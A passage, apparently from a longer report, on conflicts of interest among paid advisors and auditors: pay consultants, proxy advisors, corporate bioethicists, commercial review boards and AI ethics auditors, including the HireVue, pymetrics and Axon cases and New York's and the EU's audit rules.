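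According to research reported by Board Agenda (2024), a company was 49% more likely to appear in another company's peer group if both used the same consultant. The researchers concluded that consultants inflate pay by influencing the choice of peers. Part of the overlap may be innocent, since a consultant knows its own clients' pay best and may have many clients in one industry.

AI advisors also choose comparisons. An advisor can truthfully report that a chatbot gives harmful answers less often than four rivals that the advisor selected. To test the finding, a reader would need to know which other rivals the advisor considered and why it left them out.

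Since 2013, American companies have had to disclose more about their pay consultants, including whether a consultant's work raised a conflict of interest and how they dealt with it, according to a summary of the rules by the law firm White & Case. The SEC now wants to cut pay disclosure in general. According to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*, fewer senior officers would have to detail their earnings and companies would have to declare fewer perks. In mid-November 2026, Ervine reminded companies in *The Advisors' Blog* that this was still only a proposal.

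### Who pays for voting advice

Proxy advisors advise investors on how to vote at company meetings, for instance on board elections and the chief executive's pay. (A proxy is an authorisation to vote on a shareholder's behalf.) A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can't study every ballot, so it buys research and recommendations. The largest advisor, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, who vote at about 50,000 meetings around the world. Glass Lewis has more than 1,300.

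Glass Lewis sells its advice only to institutional investors, while ISS sells advice to investors and services to companies, according to the economics publication ProMarket. A company can pay ISS's consulting arm to help it design a pay plan or improve its governance, and ISS's research arm then tells shareholders whether to vote for that company's proposals. ISS separates the two businesses with an internal barrier, but a company may still believe that buying the consulting will help its proposals. ISS therefore has a reason to please companies, which want approval, as well as investors, who want an honest opinion.

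Tao Li (2016), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, tested whether ISS's consulting business affected its advice. Nobody could observe what ISS would have recommended without corporate clients, so Li compared its recommendations on the same companies before and after a competitor, Glass Lewis, began covering them. Glass Lewis started at different times for different companies. ISS became less favourable to management once Glass Lewis was also covering a company. This fits the explanation that investors with access to a second opinion would notice if ISS was too lenient.

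Glass Lewis chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked some just as investors were growing unhappy with their managers, in which case ISS might have become tougher anyway. The same doubt applies to Xia's finding that S&P's credit ratings improved after the investor-paid Egan-Jones began covering a company. Still, the two results are similar, whereas credit ratings got worse when Fitch, a rival that issuers also paid, gained market share. A competitor seems to discipline an advisor best when the companies being judged aren't the ones paying the competitor.

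### An advisor who gains from close votes

An advisor with no corporate clients can still have a reason to slant its advice. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) models an advisor that earns money only by selling research to shareholders. The advisor produces a detailed report for subscribers and a short recommendation that everybody can see, as happens in practice when the press or the side the advisor backed publicises it. It wants shareholders to buy the report and doesn't care who wins the vote.

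The main example is the election of directors. In a simplified version with numbers, 100 directors are standing, of whom 90 are good for the company and 10 are bad. Shareholders know these proportions but not which directors are which. The advisor knows which are which, and it can choose how much to reveal in its free recommendation.

| Free recommendation | Directors opposed | Chance that an opposed director is bad | Close votes |
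|---|---|---|---|
| Support everyone | 0 | – | 0 |
| Oppose only the 10 bad directors | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Oppose the 10 bad directors and 10 good ones | 20 | 50% | 20 |

If the advisor supports all 100 directors, shareholders rely on their existing beliefs and elect everyone by wide margins. No single investor could change a result, so none has much reason to buy the report. If the advisor opposes exactly the bad directors, shareholders learn who is bad for free and again have no reason to buy it. If it also opposes ten good directors, shareholders who see only the recommendations are unsure about 20 people. Their votes split closely, so an investor who has read the report can change the result and has a reason to buy it.

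In the model, the advisor's paid report is accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy. Only the free recommendation is biased, against whichever side shareholders expect to win. Management usually wins, so the model predicts too many recommendations against management. If shareholders expected management to lose, the advisor would side with management too often. When the two outcomes are about equally likely beforehand, the vote will be close anyway, and the advisor gains most from an uninformative recommendation.

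The advisor needs a way to oppose good directors without contradicting its own report, and Malenko and colleagues suggest that rigid rules provide one. ISS generally recommends voting against anyone who sits on more than five public company boards. In its report on such a director, ISS can praise a long career in the industry and note that the other boards take up little time, and still recommend a vote against because of the rule. Shareholders who see only the recommendation can't tell whether the advisor found a serious problem.

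Some evidence supports the model. Large funds, which are more likely to read the reports, follow ISS's rigid rules less closely than other investors do, and institutions have told interviewers that they value the reports more than the recommendations. Neither fact shows that advisors make votes close on purpose. An advisor covering 50,000 meetings would want simple rules just to save labour, and ISS's income from companies gives it a reason to favour their managers instead. Malenko and colleagues offer a theory of what a profit-seeking advisor would do, and they tested it mainly by checking that it fit known voting patterns.

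Their theory offers another explanation for some of those patterns. If advisors oppose too many good directors, a fund that backs management against an advisor's recommendation may have read the report and corrected for its slant. Researchers often take such a vote as a sign that the fund is too friendly to management.

Malenko and colleagues warn that banning recommendations and letting proxy advisors sell only the facts could make voting worse. Without recommendations, shareholders who don't read reports would elect all 100 directors, including the 10 bad ones. With slanted recommendations, 80 good directors win easily and 20 elections are close. If those 20 were decided at random, about 10 would have the wrong result, which is no better than having no recommendations. Any improvement comes from subscribers, who know which directors are good and can tip the close votes the right way, so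 the case against a ban depends on there being enough of them.

In the pay and rating markets, payment from the party being judged biased findings in its favour. In this model the voters pay, and the public verdict is biased towards whatever makes them buy more advice. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025) reach a related conclusion with a different model in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*. Their shareholders differ in how much they care about profit and social goals, and competing advisors tailor their advice to the average investor's preferences, which can skew the vote. In each case the direction of the bias depends on who pays, so changing the payer does not necessarily remove it.

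This matters for plans to have AI ethics advisors paid by the people who rely on them. An advisor that sold employers detailed reports on hiring tools, and gave each tool a free red or green mark, would be in much the same position as the advisor in the model. If it marked only bad tools red, employers would have little reason to buy the report, so marking a few sound tools red would help sales. Employers who bought the report would learn which red marks were wrong, but those who saw only the marks would turn away some honest vendors.

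### The fight over regulating proxy advisors

Politicians have mostly worried about advisors' views. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order accusing ISS and Glass Lewis, both foreign-owned, of using their influence to push political causes such as diversity and environmental goals. It directed the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisors and shareholder proposals, and to consider making the advisors register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also involved the competition and labour authorities.

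The SEC had already adopted new rules for proxy advisors between 2018 and 2020, but it suspended their enforcement in June 2021. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the legal basis of the SEC's approach, which treated voting advice that clients had paid for as campaigning for votes.

A 2025 Texas law requires proxy advisors to state prominently that their advice isn't solely in shareholders' financial interest if it takes social or environmental goals into account. They must say the same about some advice that opposes a company's board on a shareholder proposal without a written economic analysis. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law violated their constitutional right to free speech by forcing them to disparage their own work. In August 2025 a federal judge stopped Texas from enforcing the law against them while the case went on.

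In September 2026 the SEC proposed ending the federal rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote, which would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, no state requires companies to publish such proposals. The change would leave proxy advisors with fewer contested votes to advise on, though it would not regulate them directly. Investor advocates were still campaigning against it in December, when McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) offered talking points for shareholders visiting Congress.

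The case for regulating proxy advisors doesn't depend on politics. Copland and Larcker, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that these firms have no clear legal duty to act in shareholders' best interest and may have conflicts of interest. They suggest either setting standards for accuracy, transparency and accountability, or no longer requiring institutional investors to vote on every item, which would reduce demand for ready-made advice. Larcker is also one of the researchers who found no cross-selling effect among pay consultants, so his criticism doesn't come from a general suspicion of paid advisors.

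Opponents object that many of these measures protect managers from criticism. The extra duty in Texas falls only on advice that contradicts the board, so an advisor could avoid it by agreeing more often. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Regulations on Proxy Advisory Firms*, which supports more disclosure of conflicts, raised a similar worry about the SEC's 2019 plan to let companies review advice before investors received it. It argued that the delay would weaken the advisors' independence and the quality of their advice in a crowded voting season.

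The evidence on proxy advisors' bias is mixed. Li's results suggest that ISS was too kind to managers where it had no rival, which would make a penalty for criticising them the wrong remedy. The controversy model suggests that advisors oppose managers too often, which would make some burden on criticism reasonable. Nobody has measured which bias is stronger. Disclosing how much each company pays ISS's consulting arm would be relevant to Li's finding and would burden favourable and unfavourable advice equally. But given the experience with pay consultants, regulators should expect some of the consulting business to move where the rule doesn't apply.

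In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing recommendations under a single standard policy and would help clients vote according to their own policies and priorities. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024) found that about 80% of funds at one major proxy advisor already received customised advice. Without a common recommendation, Glass Lewis would find it harder to steer small investors into close votes, and politicians would have no single verdict to attack. Funds that never wrote a policy of their own would lose a cheap guide. Investors would also find it harder to compare ISS's verdict on a company with a standard one from a firm that sells nothing to companies, and that comparison probably made ISS stricter in Li's study.

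## Ethics advisors' own record in medicine and AI

Auditors, credit raters and pay consultants face pressures similar to those on ethics advisors, but ethics advisors also have their own record. It is longest in medicine, where drug and biotechnology companies paid for moral advice well before anyone sold AI audits.

### Bioethicists on company payrolls

Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and medical research. By 2001, several of the best-known Americans in the field sat on biotechnology companies' advisory boards, and others billed drug companies by the hour. Elliott, a philosopher at a university bioethics centre, attacked the practice in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001).

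Elliott's argument is more about trust than bribery. A police officer who takes money to overlook a speeding offence has taken a bribe even if the officer then writes the ticket. If litigants paid judges, the courts would lose credibility even if every ruling were fair. In Elliott's view, the public trusts bioethicists, like judges, because they seem to have no financial interest in what they judge.

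Thomas Donaldson, who ran the ethics programme at the Wharton business school, had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, whom companies pay but who stay honest to protect their reputations. Elliott replied that other people can check whether an accountant ignored false books, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist's change of mind is sincere or paid for, because ethicists start from different religions, theories and politics and are free to change their views. In the earlier trade-off formula, the chance of exposure would be close to zero, so concern for reputation wouldn't keep an advisor honest.

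Elliott cited Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, as evidence that companies punish criticism. Lilly withdrew its yearly $25,000 gift to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, after the institute's journal ran essays critical of how widely doctors prescribed antidepressants. Some bioethicists took the same episode as proof that the profession could resist its funders, because the editors had published the essays without regard to Lilly's reaction.

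Two professional societies convened a task force to answer such criticism, though they did not endorse its conclusions. Brody, Dubler and colleagues (2002), in *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, assumed that companies should be encouraged to seek ethical advice. They held that ethics expertise deserves payment like any other expertise, and that rich companies have no claim to free help. On these premises, a conflict of interest is a risk to manage and disclose, and the task force did not declare any type of engagement unacceptable, according to Brian (2012), in *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, a dissertation on ethics boards inside drug and biotechnology companies.

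Seven of the task force's ten members had consulted for such companies. Elliott counted eight who had disclosed industry funding of some kind in *Pill Pushovers* (The American Prospect, 2003). The bioethicists Youngner and Arnold dismissed the report as a "'how-to' manual for a new guild" in the same journal issue that published it. The members' experience made them well informed about the work but also gave them a stake in defending it.

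One member, Laurie Zoloth, made a stronger defence in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*. She argued that hospitals also pay ethicists and few people object, and that refusing a fee doesn't remove temptation, because unpaid advisors still get access to powerful people and secret knowledge, which help their careers. She proposed that ethicists work in groups and tell later clients who their earlier ones were. Even if she is right about unpaid advisors, Elliott's practical point may still hold, since the public can't check the advice of either paid or unpaid advisors.

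Rasmussen (2006) pointed out in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* that a company doesn't need to corrupt anybody to get a favourable opinion. It can read the published literature, find an ethicist who already agrees with its plans and ask for an honest opinion. The ethicist may never know why the company chose them. This is opinion shopping, but the company doesn't have to sound out ethicists first. Rasmussen thought outright fraud unlikely, because a favourable opinion was not worth enough to a drug company to risk a scandal. That reasoning is weaker for AI audits, which a vendor may need before cautious customers will buy.

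The evidence on whether industry money changed bioethicists' views is poor. Sharp and colleagues reviewed 460 research articles in bioethics journals in 2008 and found that only five acknowledged industry funding, which they took as a sign that companies had not captured the field. Brian points out that the review relied on voluntary disclosure and covered only empirical studies, although most bioethics writing is moral argument, where a sponsor would gain more from a friendly author. In 2002 CSPI, an American consumer advocacy group, had found that only two of 53 bioethics journals published rules requiring authors to disclose conflicts, so a lack of disclosures in such journals is weak evidence that industry funding was rare.

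### An undercover test of ethics review

Before most medical trials in the United States can begin, they need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study protects its volunteers. Universities and hospitals run many of these boards. Others are businesses that depend on fees from the companies whose studies they judge. In 2001 these businesses typically charged about $1,200 to review a study. Elliott quoted a lawyer who warned that nothing stopped a company from looking for the most lenient board, but conceded that there was no evidence that commercial boards did worse work.

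The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, tested three of the commercial boards with a fake study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a congressional committee, describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The study proposed pouring a litre of gel into each patient's abdomen to help women heal after surgery. The gel resembled several devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives as examples of significant risk. The investigators chose the three boards because their initial paperwork was lighter than other boards'.

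Coast, a board in Colorado, voted 7–0 to approve the study and described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". It asked for little more than a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast did not check the FDA's public database, where a quick search would have turned up no such clearance. It also did not ask to see the animal tests mentioned in the study plan.

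*Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012) names the two boards that rejected the study as Argus, in Arizona, and Fox, in Illinois. One asked for the animal test results, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. A member of one of these boards later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But neither board questioned the forged licence.

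Three boards are too few to say how common Coast's behaviour was. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, one approval in three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and it deliberately picked boards that looked easy to apply to. It tested no university or hospital boards, so the result can't show that commercial boards are worse. The test does show that a client with a dangerous study could get it approved by trying three boards. Two of the three turned down a paying customer, which counts against the view that paid judges always please the payer.

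Coast's wider record looks worse than the single approval. According to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* (2009), Coast had reviewed 356 studies in five years and approved them all, while its yearly revenue rose from $4.4 million to over $9.3 million. It had sent the fake company a coupon for a free review worth $1,300. If one study in a hundred had deserved refusal, a board that caught every bad one would have had a 97% chance of refusing at least one of the 356. But applicants can withdraw a weak study after hostile comments, as the investigators did with the two stricter boards, so a careful board might also record few formal refusals.

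Greed may explain Coast's mistake, but a lazy board with no commercial interest could also skip a database search. Coast's chief executive told Congress that the GAO had broken the law by deceiving the firm. In a later statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, Coast admitted that relying on its members' credentials had been a mistake.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that commercial boards' share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two companies, Advarra and WCG, now handle nearly all the American drug trials that for-profit boards review, according to Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic funder. Clients therefore have fewer firms to shop among, but either firm would lose a lot of business if a large drug company switched to the other.

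### What AI auditors say about their work

No one has tested AI ethics auditors undercover, and most of what outsiders know about their work comes from asking them. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of these audited other companies' systems, and five had in-house auditors. The organisations included specialist consultancies, software firms, law firms, banks and insurers.

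Most interviewees said clients wanted an audit because of regulation, above all the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. Reputation came second. One auditor said engagements had started after a public backlash put pressure on the company. Others described chief executives who believed in the work, or companies that first sought audits for their reputation and continued because they learned their models weren't good enough to use. Requests came from data scientists, executives and risk managers, who sometimes wanted different things.

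Auditors and clients set the scope together and often kept negotiating it during the audit. External auditors also hoped for further engagements, usually a mix of auditing and consulting. Under those conditions, a client can steer the auditor away from an awkward subject before the work starts, so it hardly needs to ask for a lenient finding. Most audits focused on bias, privacy and whether the model's decisions could be explained. Auditors seldom spoke to the public or to vulnerable groups. If making a model fairer also made it less accurate, the client decided which version to use.

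Some auditors also repaired what they examined. One described removing 20 inputs from a client's model, which greatly reduced its disparate impact. That probably helps the people the model is used to judge. But an auditor who then vouches for the repaired model is reviewing their own work, much like an advisor who diagnoses a problem and also sells the remedy.

Nearly every audit produced a technical report, almost always for readers inside the company. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the auditors did not control it. Some auditors suspected that clients reworked their reports to satisfy regulators. One suggested writing a report for internal use and then editing it into a public version for customers. This could be harmless, but it also fits what economic theory would lead one to expect, which is a frank memo and a gentler summary.

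Few interviewees had thought about how to tell whether an audit had succeeded, and some were surprised by the question. Many judged success by whether the client carried out the recommendations. That is a sensible aim for a consultant, but it creates a subtle problem for an auditor, because clients are most likely to carry out the recommendations they already find acceptable.

Schiff and colleagues concluded that most external audits did not yet meet the usual criteria of independence and open reporting. They thought it too early to call this a failure, because auditors were building methods that a stricter system could use later. Their evidence supports the finding about current audits better than the prediction about later use. They found interviewees partly through their own networks, about two-thirds of those they approached did not take part, and nobody compared the auditors' reports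 with the systems they covered. The interviews therefore show how much room auditors had to reassure clients, but not how often they did so.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), published in the same year as Schiff and colleagues' interviews, covers more people in less depth. It surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures, and recommended that the law force companies to disclose the main parts of audit findings. Schiff and colleagues note that the survey found almost no use of common standards, whereas their own interviewees mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks and seemed to be converging on the AI Act and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Practice has developed further since 2022, mostly in response to the law. New York's rules now make some results public, and more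 firms sell audits. Even with these frameworks, auditors lack a threshold for how much bias is too much, and several interviewees said nobody could give them one.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews, and for years it analysed applicants' faces as well as their words. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a specialist in AI fairness, quit the company's outside advisory board in 2019 over its resistance to dropping video analysis, according to Low (2021). EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In early 2020, HireVue stopped including visual analysis in new assessments.

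In January 2021 HireVue announced that it would remove facial analysis from its older assessments too, and on the same day it released ORCAA's audit. Its press release quoted the favourable verdict with the company's name inserted in square brackets before the word "assessments", which makes the verdict sound as if it covered everything the company sold. The next sentence disclosed that ORCAA had examined only one assessment, and SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* clarified that this was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms.

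ORCAA's report includes the steps HireVue was taking to address its findings, so the auditors had evidently found things to improve. But readers had to get the report from HireVue, the client. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, directed them there from ORCAA's own website. HireVue also announced that the two firms would go on working together, which is normal in consulting but awkward when the consultant is also judging the client.

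It is hard to tell from the sequence of events whose warning led HireVue to end visual analysis. HireVue said it made the decision proactively and independently of the audit. Low objected that the decision came many months after widespread criticism, and that the company took credit for having an expert board without mentioning why its fairness expert had left. The advisor who resigned, the privacy group and the company's own staff could all have contributed. ORCAA's audit is the least likely cause, since the company had dropped the feature from new products a year earlier.

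In 2023 HireVue hired a different firm, DCI Consulting Group, to test its algorithms for race and gender bias under New York's law (HireVue, 2023). The law requires statistics on how the tool treats each group, and DCI specialises in that kind of compliance work. That may well explain the change, although switching auditors can also be a sign of opinion shopping.

### The pymetrics audit

The audit of Pymetrics by academics at Northeastern University had better safeguards than HireVue's, including a grant paid up front, the right to publish any result, and a contract that outsiders can read.

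Most of these terms protect the audit's findings, but none determined what the audit would examine. The auditors tested the company's fairness check and looked at whether staff could bypass it. They did not test whether the games predict job performance, or examine outcomes for real applicants, where the later study found adverse impact.

The 2021 conference paper about the audit also listed four pymetrics employees as co-authors, including the chief executive. They could correct mistakes about how the system worked, but their co-authorship makes the published judgment on their own product look less independent, even if it changed none of the results.

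### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI in policing. The board published its reports, and in 2019 advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. This is a rare public example of a company accepting unwelcome advice about a product it could have sold.

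The relationship broke down over drones. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, meant for situations in which an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools, a plan that went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine members resigned within days, saying they had pleaded with the company beforehand to pull back. Axon paused the project.

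Here the advisors opposed Axon rather than reassuring it, probably in part because they were academics, lawyers and campaigners whose careers didn't depend on the company and who were used to publishing their views. But their vote alone did not stop the company, and the pause came only after the public outcry and the resignations.

A client can also accept a warning and later stop following it. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for six years, but in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of several thousand people.

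### Warnings that nobody outside sees

The HireVue and pymetrics cases are well known because the companies publicised their audits, and Axon's vote on drones became news because the company overrode it. If Axon had quietly accepted the vote, nobody would have resigned and the vote would have drawn far less attention. Similarly, if HireVue had dropped video analysis when its advisor asked, he would have had no reason to leave, and few people would have heard of his advice.

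Advisors' successes are easy to miss. One auditor who removed 20 inputs from a client's model seems to have changed the outcome for real people, but the case is known only from an anonymous remark in an interview. Another of Schiff and colleagues' interviewees said that clients had stopped using several of the systems the firm had audited. Outsiders can't tell whether the audits persuaded those clients or the products had simply failed.

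Even ethics advisors may not know whether clients use their advice. Brian describes two small surveys by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Ten of eleven biotechnology companies said they had put ethics consultants' advice into company policy, and none said they had ignored it. A third of 21 consultants didn't know whether or how clients had used their advice, although on average they rated their own usefulness at eight out of ten. Few companies answered, and companies have an obvious reason to say they listen, so the surveys show only that clients probably follow some of the advice.

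False reassurance is also easy to miss, because outsiders seldom trace a fault back to the advisor. The two gaps skew the record in opposite directions, and the known cases aren't enough to tell which is larger. Suppose advisors examine 100 seriously faulty systems in each of two imaginary markets.

| What happens to the faulty system | Market where advisors usually warn | Market where advisors usually reassure |
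|---|---|---|
| Advisor warns, and the client quietly fixes or drops it | 70 | 10 |
| Advisor warns, the client goes ahead, and the advisor says so publicly | 4 | 4 |
| Advisor warns, the client goes ahead, and the advisor stays silent | 6 | 6 |
| Advisor reassures, and the fault comes to light | 4 | 4 |
| Advisor reassures, and the fault stays hidden | 16 | 76 |

In both markets the public hears of four advisors who spoke out and four who gave false reassurance, so advisors appear to fail about half the time. The true rate of false reassurance is 20% in the first market and 80% in the second. The public records look the same because 20% of false reassurances come to light in the first market and only 5% in the second. Someone who knew the exposure rate could calculate the true rate of false reassurance, but nobody has measured the exposure rate for AI systems.

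Confidentiality widens the gaps in the record. Zoloth said that bioethicists who consult for a company first sign a non-disclosure form. As an example of what can happen to someone who breaks such an agreement, Elliott described the case of Nancy Olivieri, a Toronto researcher who went public with worries about a drug she was testing for its manufacturer, Apotex. The company threatened legal action, and her hospital tried to dismiss her. An AI advisor who has signed similar terms and sees a client ignore a warning has good reason to decide that giving the warning fulfilled their duty.

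More case studies won't solve this, because they draw on cases that were publicised. An undercover test like the GAO's avoids the problem because investigators choose in advance which boards to approach and count every answer, including refusals that no real client would have publicised. In its 2023 report, the GAO suggested submitting fake studies as one of several ways for regulators to measure whether review boards protect volunteers. Health officials discussed the options with experts but did not adopt a new measure.

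## Laws that require or license AI auditors

A law can bring hidden findings into the open by requiring companies to commission an audit and publish the result. New York City was the first to do this for commercial AI, with its rules for hiring tools. The European Union does it for the largest online platforms, and Illinois will do it for the biggest AI developers from 2028. All three let the client choose and pay the auditor, so they are a test of how much compulsory publication can achieve on its own.

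### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The auditor works out how often the tool favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and divides each rate by that of the most favoured group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

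The department's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They disqualify anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The rules don't limit the fee, and they allow the employer or vendor to pay it. Because the ban on jobs and financial interests applies only during the audit, an auditor can start a consulting contract with the same client as soon as the audit ends.

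In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about the tool. The students found reports for 18 employers and notices for 13. The 373 employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law. Some use no such tool, some use one and have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, and some may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

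### How bad results disappear without a false report

Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on work history. The employer needs an audit because the score has the most weight. If it cuts the score to 30%, raises the other two to 35% each and doesn't use the score alone to decide whom to interview, it no longer needs an audit, even though the tool is just as biased as before.

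Suppose that 200 employers use such tools and each pays for a private trial audit. The auditors, who are honest and competent, find that 150 tools have ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths mark, and 50 have ratios below it. Of the 150 employers with good results, 60 publish and the rest decide that the law doesn't cover them. Of the 50 with bad results, two publish and 48 change the weights or stop counting the tool as covered. The public sees 62 audits, of which 60 (97%) have ratios above 0.8, compared with 75% of all the trial audits.

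No auditor lied, and no employer had to approach a second one. Unlike opinion shopping, which requires advisors who disagree, this method works even if every auditor would reach the same result.

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which they suggested might be due to employers' discretion. Some vendors may also have fixed their tools before the audit, and some tools may have been fair to begin with. Pooling could also have raised the ratios, since an audit may combine data from many employers and the rules don't require a separate figure for each job. The adverse impact in pymetrics' tool disappeared when researchers pooled the positions.

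Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed auditors and other people working under the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies thought their products were exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also criticised the law's basic assumption that publishing a ratio would stop employers from using a biased tool. Interviews can't measure how common each problem was, but these help explain the low count of published audits.

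Fines do little to offset the temptation to stay silent. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used a tool without an audit every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,000, but only if the violations were detected.

The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city was unlikely to notice violations of the law. The department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies. This suggests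 that the city had mostly not checked whether a lack of reported violations meant that companies were complying.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. New York's system has partly done so, because employers can show good ratios to customers and courts and usually keep bad ones private.

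### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act removes much of that discretion. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. A company on the list can't avoid an audit by describing its use of algorithms differently.

Each platform must pay for an audit at least once a year. The law requires the audit to assess whether the platform meets its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has signed. Those duties include assessing the risks that its services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or elections. The auditor must give a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.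 The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. This limit on cross-selling is stricter than New York's, but it has the same gap as the EU's rules for ESG raters, since a large contract for tax advice would still be legal.

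The first reports appeared in late 2024. Meta and Google had hired EY, and TikTok had hired KPMG. Several platforms had to publish negative conclusions from auditors they had chosen and were paying. This is good evidence that auditors paid by their clients sometimes do warn them. It also fits the economic theory, because a client has fewer ways to reward a flattering answer when it didn't write the questions and must publish the results.

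The number of negative verdicts is a poor guide to how candid the auditors were, because under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor examines 50 duties and has a 4% chance of marking each one negative, independently of the rest, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%, even though 96% of the conclusions would be favourable on average. Counting conclusions duty by duty is more informative, but it gives a missing contact address the same weight as a careless assessment of risks to children.

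A negative conclusion also shows only that the auditor reported some faults. The auditors in Gujarat reported some too, but missed most of the plants that broke the limit for soot and dust. An auditor who wanted to look independent without upsetting the client could report several small breaches that are cheap to fix and understate the expensive one. There is no evidence that the platforms' auditors did this, but the published verdicts would look much the same if they had.

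A fair test would compare the auditors' conclusions with those of someone the platforms don't pay, such as the Commission, which runs its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. Auditors would look lenient if they had regularly passed platforms on duties that the Commission later found them to be breaching, and candid if they had reported the failures first. One fine covers only a few duties at one company, though. An auditor who knows that the Commission is investigating a duty also has little to gain by approving it, so the comparison would be more informative for duties that nobody was investigating at the time of the audit.

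The Act also lets researchers vetted by regulators obtain platforms' data for projects on the same kinds of risk. They propose their own questions and could test an auditor's conclusion without depending on the client's fee. However, they study only the topics they apply for and don't repeat the audit.

Before any of these reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) doubted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the audits would do what lawmakers hoped. They expected the established accounting firms to take over the work and reduce difficult questions about speech, children and democracy to standard checklists. They also warned that the work could pass through contractors and subcontractors until nobody was clearly responsible for the result, and that tight deadlines and the firms' many other lines of business would weaken the audits further.

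The choice of EY and KPMG fits the first part of that prediction. It is harder to judge from verdicts alone whether the predicted checklists followed, because an auditor can confirm that a platform has assessed a risk without checking the quality of the assessment. Terzis and colleagues point out that neither the Digital Services Act nor Britain's similar Online Safety Act specifies how companies should study constantly changing systems. A platform can't drop a subject from the audit, but it has considerable freedom over how to measure it.

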